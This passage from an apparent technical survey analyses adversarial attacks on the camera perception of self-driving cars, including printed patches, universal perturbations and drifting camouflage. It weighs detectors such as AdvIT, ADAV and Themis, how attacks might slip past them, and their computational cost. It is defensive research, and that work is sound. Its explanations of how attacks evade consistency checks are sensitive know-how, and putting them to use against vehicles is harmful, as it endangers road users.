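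Printed patterns should also survive the slight blur and random displacements that help AdvIT against fine noise. Fernandez and colleagues designed their roadside patches by randomly shifting the image by up to 5 pixels, varying its brightness by up to 10%, and keeping only what still worked. They also favoured smooth patterns that a printer can reproduce.

### One pattern for a whole video

In the table, the fixed noise also stays in place wherever nothing moves. Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) worked with this situation in *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, using videos from fixed cameras, including one above a street crossing in Michigan. They computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern added unchanged to every frame of a video, and designed it to lie mostly in the background.

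The object detection network, Mask R-CNN, found far fewer objects under the attack. It produced 6% as many boxes as on the clean video for a set of surveillance videos, and 19% as many at the street crossing.

Jacob and colleagues did not test a detector, but the consequence for AdvIT is fairly clear. When the camera is fixed, as in a car waiting at a red light, warping leaves most of the pattern in place, so the pseudo frame is almost as badly affected as the real one. AdvIT's box score also averages over the boxes in the pseudo frame, so there is nothing to average if the attack removes them all. A program has to treat two empty lists as agreement to avoid raising an alarm on every empty street, so it would also accept a busy street from which the attack had removed every box.

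The researchers name the fixed camera as a limitation of their attack. On a moving car, warping shifts the pattern by different amounts in different parts of the picture, which should help the defender. But the shift is close to zero around the point the car is driving towards, which may be where it matters most because distant road users often appear there. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a parked car 50 metres ahead and 100 pixels from that point shifts by only about 0.9 pixels between frames. Going back five frames, as AdvIT can, increases the shift to almost 5 pixels.

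Even a larger shift may not be enough, because a universal pattern might tolerate displacement better than noise made for a single frame. It has to work on many frames with different content, so it can't be as finely tuned to the pixels beneath it. Testing AdvIT with such a pattern on driving video would show whether this is true.

### A camouflage whose effect grows with the viewing angle

The camouflage in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) uses the change in viewing angle to make a vehicle's estimated position drift sideways, whereas a painted pattern normally has to work from every angle the camera sees. Ju, Zhang and colleagues tested it on three networks that estimate 3D bounding boxes, using 220 scenes from nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras per car. In the two main groups of scenes, the box was off by an average of 0.12 metres in the first frame, 0.29 in the second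 and 0.52 in the third. The error grew steadily in 71% of cases. The path-planning software then treated the drift as a vehicle cutting in and braked hard in 55% or 62% of cases, depending on the planner.

The paper's headline success rate of 87.5% comes from a group of only eight scenes, and the researchers optimized the pattern on the same scenes they used to test it. They also drew the camouflage into recorded images with a graphics program rather than painting a real vehicle.

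A comparison of neighbouring frames would probably miss this attack. The position error grows by 0.17 metres from the first frame to the second and by 0.23 metres from the second to the third. For a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, these shifts lower the IoU of the two boxes to about 0.83 and 0.77. Those values are close to the 0.80 to 0.90 that the AdvIT example assumes for a clean frame, so a threshold strict enough to catch the attack would also flag ordinary variation. PercepGuard, which compares an object's movement with its label, would probably detect no mismatch, because the object labelled as a car still moves like one.

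The smooth drift also makes the attack more effective. Removing the part of the design that makes the error grow evenly reduced the final error for one of the networks only from 0.68 to 0.51 metres. But the rate of hard braking fell from 57.5% to 26.7% with one planner and from 65% to 41.7% with the other. Because the planners respond more strongly to consistent motion, the attacker can make the motion look consistent without reducing the damage.

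A monitor could instead follow the vehicle's pixels over several frames. The camouflage changes the estimated position, but the vehicle's outline still moves normally. Between the first and third frames, the false drift reaches 0.4 metres, which would lower the IoU to about 0.64. Flow errors also accumulate, so this might not work.

Comparing two different networks looks more promising, because the camouflage transferred poorly. A pattern that moved one network's box by 0.68 metres moved the other two networks' boxes by at most 0.05 metres. Under this attack, two networks that normally agree on a car's position would differ by more than a third of its width. Ju and colleagues mention consistency checks as a possible defence but didn't test any.

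### The moment a patch comes into view

Fernandez and colleagues argue that a rule requiring three to five frames to agree would fail against their roadside patches, because the wrong output lasts for six to eight samples. Their argument seems right for a rule that accepts an output once it has been stable for a few frames.

The figures for the bus shelter are plausible. At 30 km/h, the car travels about 4 metres in the half second between samples, so the 30 metres from which the patch is visible give about seven samples. The highway figures are inconsistent unless the simulated car slowed down a great deal. The researchers state that the patches don't work from 30 metres or more, and at 85 km/h only two or three samples fall within the last 30 metres, yet the reported failures last 6.9 to 7.8 samples on average.

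The limited range helps the defender. If the network detects a pedestrian at 35 metres and the patch takes effect at 25, the pedestrian disappears from the output between those distances, and a frame-to-frame check has one chance to detect the change. ADAV assumes a clean start and stores repaired outputs to try to preserve this chance. The check has the same chance against any patch that enters the view after the monitor has started, unless the patch's effect grows as gradually as that of the camouflage.

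But a single mismatch can be hard to distinguish from normal behaviour. Even without a patch, the three models failed to mention the pedestrian in 5 to 10% of frames. If these omissions were independent, the models would mention the pedestrian in only one of two neighbouring samples about 10 to 18% of the time. An ordinary object detection network may be more consistent, but a threshold would still have to allow for its occasional misses.

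The mismatch also appears only if the network detected the pedestrian before the patch took effect. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked bus when the patch is already working, they are missing from every output, so there is no mismatch between frames.

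## Computation added per frame

A camera that delivers 20 frames a second leaves 50 milliseconds (ms) to process each frame, and one that delivers 30 leaves 33 ms. The perception network and the detector both have to run in that time. If they share a processor and the network takes 30 of the 50 ms, the detector has 20 ms left.

This limit concerns throughput, the number of frames a system can process per second. Delay, the time between a frame's arrival and its result, can be much longer than the interval between frames. Suppose one processor takes 40 ms to segment each frame and a second takes another 40 ms to check the result. Each can accept a new frame every 40 ms, so the system handles 25 frames a second, but each check finishes 80 ms after the frame arrives. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.1 metres in those 80 ms.

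The effect of the delay depends on whether the car acts on the network's output at once and responds to any alarm later, or waits for the check. Waiting keeps the car from acting on a bad frame, but also slows its reaction to every real obstacle.

The car runs its perception network on every frame with or without a detector, so this section counts only the computation the detector adds. It measures that computation in passes, where one pass is one run of the network on one full frame.

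### The crop check

Xiao and colleagues report the crop check's AUC for different numbers of crops but no timings. The cost is easy to estimate for the networks they used, because the work in a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. A 512-pixel crop has 262,144 pixels, an eighth of a full Cityscapes frame, so a pair of crops costs a quarter of a pass and K pairs cost K/4:

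| Pairs of crops | Extra passes, Cityscapes | Extra passes, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 28 |

The BDD100K figures are higher only because its frames are smaller, so a pass takes less time. The crops take the same time on both datasets. If the network needs 20 ms for a Cityscapes frame, five pairs take about 25 ms and 50 pairs about 250 ms. On a shared processor, the network and five pairs would take 45 ms together, which is fast enough for 20 frames a second but not for 30.

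Five pairs look like a sensible choice. On Cityscapes, they were enough for an AUC of 100% and took one more pass than a single pair. Using 50 pairs adds another 11 passes with no measured gain. The blur check takes one pass, so five pairs of crops need only slightly more computation on Cityscapes, and they remained far more effective when the attacker knew the method.

Batching can reduce the delay. A graphics processor (GPU) can run all ten crops together because they are the same size and don't depend on one another, and it can start before the whole-frame result is ready. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, so batching helps most when a single crop would leave part of the GPU idle. Crops of random size would need padding to a common size first.

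A car could also run one pair per frame and average the scores over five frames. This reduces the added computation to a quarter of a pass per frame, but the average would include scores from clean frames at the start of an attack, and an attack on a single frame might not change the average enough to be detected.

The untested variant suggested earlier against local attacks, which compares each crop with the whole-frame output, would need only one crop per comparison, so five comparisons would take 0.63 passes. The detector can't reduce computation further by reusing the network's internal features from the whole frame, because the surroundings that the crop is supposed to remove have already influenced those features.

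The estimate is lower for transformer networks that compare every part of the image with every other part. A crop with an eighth of the pixels needs only a 64th of these comparisons, so ten crops need about 16% as many as one full frame. The rest of the network's computation still grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and many transformers limit the comparisons to save time, so the total for ten crops would be between 16% and 125% of the computation for a full frame.

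### Warping images

AdvIT needs a flow estimate and an extra pass for each of the k earlier frames it uses. If F is the time for one flow estimate and P the time for one pass, the added time without batching is about

k × (F + P)

Warping the pixels and comparing the outputs take comparatively little time. With F = 15 ms and P = 20 ms, the detector adds 35 ms for k = 1, 105 ms for k = 3 and 175 ms for k = 5. Including the car's own pass, the total for k = 1 is 55 ms on a single processor.

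The extra frames help some tasks more than others. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, one earlier frame was enough for segmentation. For object detection under strong noise, the AUC rose when the number of earlier frames went from one to three, and again from three to five. With the times assumed above, each of these two steps adds 70 ms per frame.

Batching helps less here than with crops. A GPU can estimate the k flows together and then process the k pseudo frames together, but it can't start the second step until it has the flow, which depends on the current frame. Even with unlimited hardware, the result arrives no sooner than F + P after the frame, while the crop check could finish in less than one pass.

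A defender could avoid computing most of the flow estimates by reusing old ones. If a point moved 3 pixels from one frame to the next and 4 pixels to the frame after that, it moved 7 in total. The monitor would estimate only the newest flow and add it to the stored ones, although the errors would also add up. It would still need k passes, because every pseudo frame has to show the current moment and is therefore new.

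Xiao and colleagues describe AdvIT's detection time of 0.03 to 0.4 seconds as real-time, but they don't link the range to a task, a device or a number of earlier frames in their abstract, which makes it hard to apply to a car. The lower end, 30 ms, just fits between two frames at 30 frames a second if the detector has its own processor. The upper end is too slow to count as real time for a driving camera, because it spans 8 frames at 20 frames a second and 12 at 30, and a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time.

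A detector that takes 0.4 seconds per frame could still check every eighth frame at 20 frames a second. If it checked at fixed intervals, an attacker who knew the timing could avoid the checked frames. Picking frames at random with the same average frequency would be safer. The detector would then check at least one frame of a 30-frame attack about 98% of the time, but of a three-frame attack only about 33% of the time. The attack on object trackers by Jia and colleagues succeeded with three frames.

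### Warping outputs

Output warping needs one flow estimate per frame and no extra pass. The monitor must also store the previous label map, which takes about 2 megabytes for a Cityscapes frame at one byte per pixel.

The c-flow score for pedestrians needs one new flow estimate per frame too. It uses the flow from six frames, but the monitor only has to store one median per pedestrian for each earlier frame. The monitor could also estimate flow only around the pedestrians, which would save a lot of computation on an empty road and less on a crowded one.

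Under the same timing assumptions used for AdvIT, output warping would add about 15 ms per frame, less than half the time AdvIT adds with one earlier frame. Whether 15 ms is realistic depends on the flow estimator.

### How fast flow estimators are

In results its developers presented in 2017, FlowNet 2.0, the flow estimator in AdvIT, ran at about 8 frames a second on a GTX 1080 desktop graphics card, with frames of 1,024 by 436 pixels. A full Cityscapes frame has 4.7 times as many pixels. If the time grows in proportion, one flow estimate would take about 0.6 seconds on that card, and five would take about 3 seconds.

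AdvIT's reported times look surprisingly short, because at 0.03 seconds the whole check would take a quarter of the time FlowNet 2.0 needed for a single estimate at the smaller size. Xiao and colleagues presumably used smaller images, a faster card or one of the quicker versions of FlowNet 2.0 for at least some tasks. The figures therefore don't show that AdvIT could process full-size driving frames in 0.4 seconds.

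RAFT, the network used for the c-flow results, processed about 10 frames a second at 1,088 by 436 pixels on a GTX 1080 Ti in 2020. The computation it needs can grow faster than the number of pixels because it compares every position in one frame with every position in the other.

Newer estimators are considerably faster. SEA-RAFT, a 2024 successor to RAFT, reports about 21 frames a second for its smallest version on an RTX 3090 at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, almost the size of a Cityscapes frame. Each estimate therefore takes about 48 ms, just under the 50 ms available at 20 frames a second, on a powerful desktop card that does nothing else.

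Embedded hardware is closer to what a car can carry. The NeuFlow v2 paper, also from 2024, reports processing more than 20 frames a second on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board, at 512 by 384 pixels. A full-size Cityscapes frame has nearly 11 times as many pixels, so one flow estimate could take about half a second.

Shrinking the frames before estimating the flow reduces computation time. NeuFlow v2 would take about 33 ms for a Cityscapes frame shrunk to 512 by 256 pixels. The flow then has to be scaled back up, which turns a one-pixel error in the small frame into a four-pixel error in the large one. An error of that size lowers the IoU to 0.43 for a pedestrian 10 pixels wide but would hardly matter for a nearby car, so the loss of accuracy mainly affects distant road users.

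Some chips, such as Nvidia's Orin for vehicles and robots, also have a separate circuit for optical flow. Such a circuit would leave the GPU free for the perception network, so output warping could add almost no load to the GPU. The detector's threshold would have to be set with flow from that circuit, though, because the temporal consistency scores of Varghese and colleagues depended on the choice of flow estimator.

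### Checks without optical flow

ADAV has the most useful timings because they separate clean video from attacked video. In *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, Mu measured several defences with the YOLOv5s network on a T4, a GPU for data centres:

| Defence | Clean video, frames per second | Attacked video, frames per second |
|---|---|---|
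| None | 63 | 63 |
| ADAV | 56 | 20 |
| Smoothing of fine detail (LGS) | 35 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 8 | 8 |
| Universal Defense Frame (a fixed border around the image) | 63 | 62 |

ADAV adds about 2 ms per frame on clean video, because it only compares the new output with a stored one. Under attack, the average time per frame rises from 16 to 50 ms. A second pass takes about 16 of the additional 34 ms, and calculating the gradient and finding and covering the patch take the other 18 ms or so.

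The reported rate of 56 frames a second for clean video may be slightly too high. Mu's precision and recall imply that ADAV flags about 19% of clean frames. If each of these took 50 ms and the others 16 ms, the average would be 22 ms, or 45 frames a second. Averaging the frame rates instead of the times gives 55, close to the reported figure, so Mu may have calculated it that way. Alternatively, a false flag may take less time to process than a real one, because ADAV need not run the network again if it finds nothing to cover. At either rate, ADAV is fast enough for clean video at 30 frames a second.

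If attacked video arrives at 30 frames per second and ADAV processes only 20, its output is one second behind after three seconds. The car would have to skip every third frame to keep up. The queue of earlier outputs would then hold 10 results per half second instead of 15, so ADAV would have to find its reference by time rather than by counting frames.

LGS can process 30 frames a second even during an attack, although it restores less accuracy than ADAV. The border adds almost no computation, but the network was slightly less accurate under attack with the border than with no defence.

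An attacker might also slow the perception network itself, as the ghost objects of Chen and colleagues do. In *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025), attacks of this type reduced object detection to 13 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX, an embedded board. At 77 ms per frame, object detection alone took longer than the 33 ms available at 30 frames a second. Special training brought the speed back to 43 frames a second, which leaves about 10 ms per frame for a consistency check. That is enough for ADAV's comparison on a similar device but probably not for optical flow.

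AD² is a separate small network, so it does not need optical flow or another pass through the driving system. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) measured 0.16 ms per sample for AD² and 0.26 ms for the rival classifier CyberDet on a Quadro RTX 5000 workstation GPU. With 1.1 million parameters, AD² is about a twentieth of CyberDet's size but only 1.6 times as fast. Parameter count is a poor guide to speed because a network can apply the same parameters at many positions in an image.

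At 0.16 ms per sample, AD² would use about 0.3% of a 50 ms budget. The delay in a car could be longer. A GPU that processes 64 samples together in 10 ms also averages 0.16 ms per sample, but a car has only one new sample at a time. Loading and resizing the camera images takes time too. Even a 20-fold increase would bring the time to only 3.2 ms. Sahu and colleagues leave real-time use in a car to future work.

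AD² turns each image into 64 numbers before comparing images across cameras and moments, so a car could keep the numbers for the three previous images and process only the three new ones. This would roughly halve the work in that part of the network.

Of the other two detectors without optical flow, Li and Velipasalar's adds one pass per frame because it runs the network again on a simplified copy of the frame. The Qualcomm detector compares the boxes from object detection with those from instance segmentation. A car that already runs both only has to add the comparison, while any other car has to run a second network on every frame.

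Cleaning a video usually takes much more computation than checking it. In the action recognition tests by Song and colleagues, their own cleaning method increased the running time to between 1.7 and 4.4 times normal. DiffPure, which removes noise with a generative image model, increased it to between 43 and 74 times normal. A network that normally needs 20 ms would take 34 to 88 ms with the first method and about 0.9 to 1.5 seconds with DiffPure. A car could clean only the frames that a faster check has flagged, but DiffPure would still be too slow to help it react.

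### Themis: using flow the car already has

Some video detectors already use optical flow to save computation. They run the full network only on occasional key frames. For the frames in between, they warp the network's internal features along the flow and run only the last part of the network, which takes little computation. *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes Themis, a defence built around this idea, with every tenth frame as a key frame.

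Themis looks for patches rather than for disagreement between frames. On a key frame, it works as follows:

1. Find the strongest responses in the network's first layer. A patch tends to concentrate them in one place.
2. Mark each area with many strong responses as a candidate.
3. Cover one candidate at a time and run the network again.
4. If covering one candidate gives a different result from covering any of the others, treat that candidate as the patch. If there is only one candidate, compare the result with that for the uncovered image.

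Between key frames, Themis avoids repeating the search by either moving the covered area along the optical flow or warping the cleaned features from the key frame. Warping requires no extra flow estimation because the video detector already needs the same flow. Moving the covered area suits systems that run the full network on every frame, but estimating the flow is extra computation for them.

With three candidates per key frame, Themis would need three extra runs every ten frames, or 0.3 per frame on average. All three fall on the key frame, which needs four runs instead of the usual one. Han and colleagues reduce this peak by recalculating only the area around each covered region. In their example, covering a 50 by 50 pixel region of a 224 by 224 image requires recalculating a 53 by 53 area in the first layer, under 6% of the image. The area grows in later layers as the influence of the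 covered pixels spreads.

They also designed circuits for the search and the final decision, which add 1.08% to the hardware of a neural network accelerator. The search runs alongside the normal pass without delaying it. They measured the search as taking less than 0.5% as long as the repeated runs.

Themis was tested on people who walked in front of a camera wearing shirts with a printed patch. The undefended systems detected them less than 5% of the time, and Themis raised the detection rate to above 93.8%. Skipping the search on nine frames out of ten lowered that rate by less than 5 points. The test didn't include driving scenes, and a patch seen from a moving car changes size much faster than one on a walking person.

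If the flow is shared, output warping would also add very little computation, but most of the comparisons would not be useful. Between key frames, the video detector's output already comes from warped features, so the previous output, warped along the same flow, will match the current one almost automatically, even if the key frame was attacked. Only a new key frame provides independent evidence. At 30 frames a second, that leaves three useful comparisons a second instead of 30, and an error in one key frame can last for a third of a second before the next comparison.

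The table below lists the computation added per frame. An asterisk marks an entry derived from the detector's design, and a dash marks an entry without a figure. ADAV's times include the normal pass.

| Detector | Extra passes | Flow estimates | Measured time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop check, 5 pairs, Cityscapes | 1.25* | 0* | – | – |
| Crop check, 50 pairs, Cityscapes | 12.5* | 0* | – | – |
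| Crop check, 5 pairs, BDD100K | 2.8* | 0* | – | – |
| AdvIT, k earlier frames | k* | k* | 30–400 ms | – |
| Output warping, c-flow | 0* | 1* | – | – |
| ADAV, clean video | 0 unless flagged* | 0* | 18 ms (56 frames a second) | T4 |
| ADAV, attacked video | 1, plus a gradient* | 0* | 50 ms (20 frames a second) | T4 |
| Li and Velipasalar | 1* | 0* | – | – |
| Qualcomm detector | 1 other network, or 0 if the car already runs both* | 0* | – | – |
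| AD² | 0, plus its own small network* | 0* | 0.16 ms per sample | Quadro RTX 5000 |
| Themis, 3 candidates per key frame | 0.3 on average, before reuse* | 0 if the video detector already computes flow, otherwise about 1* | – | Accelerator with added circuits |
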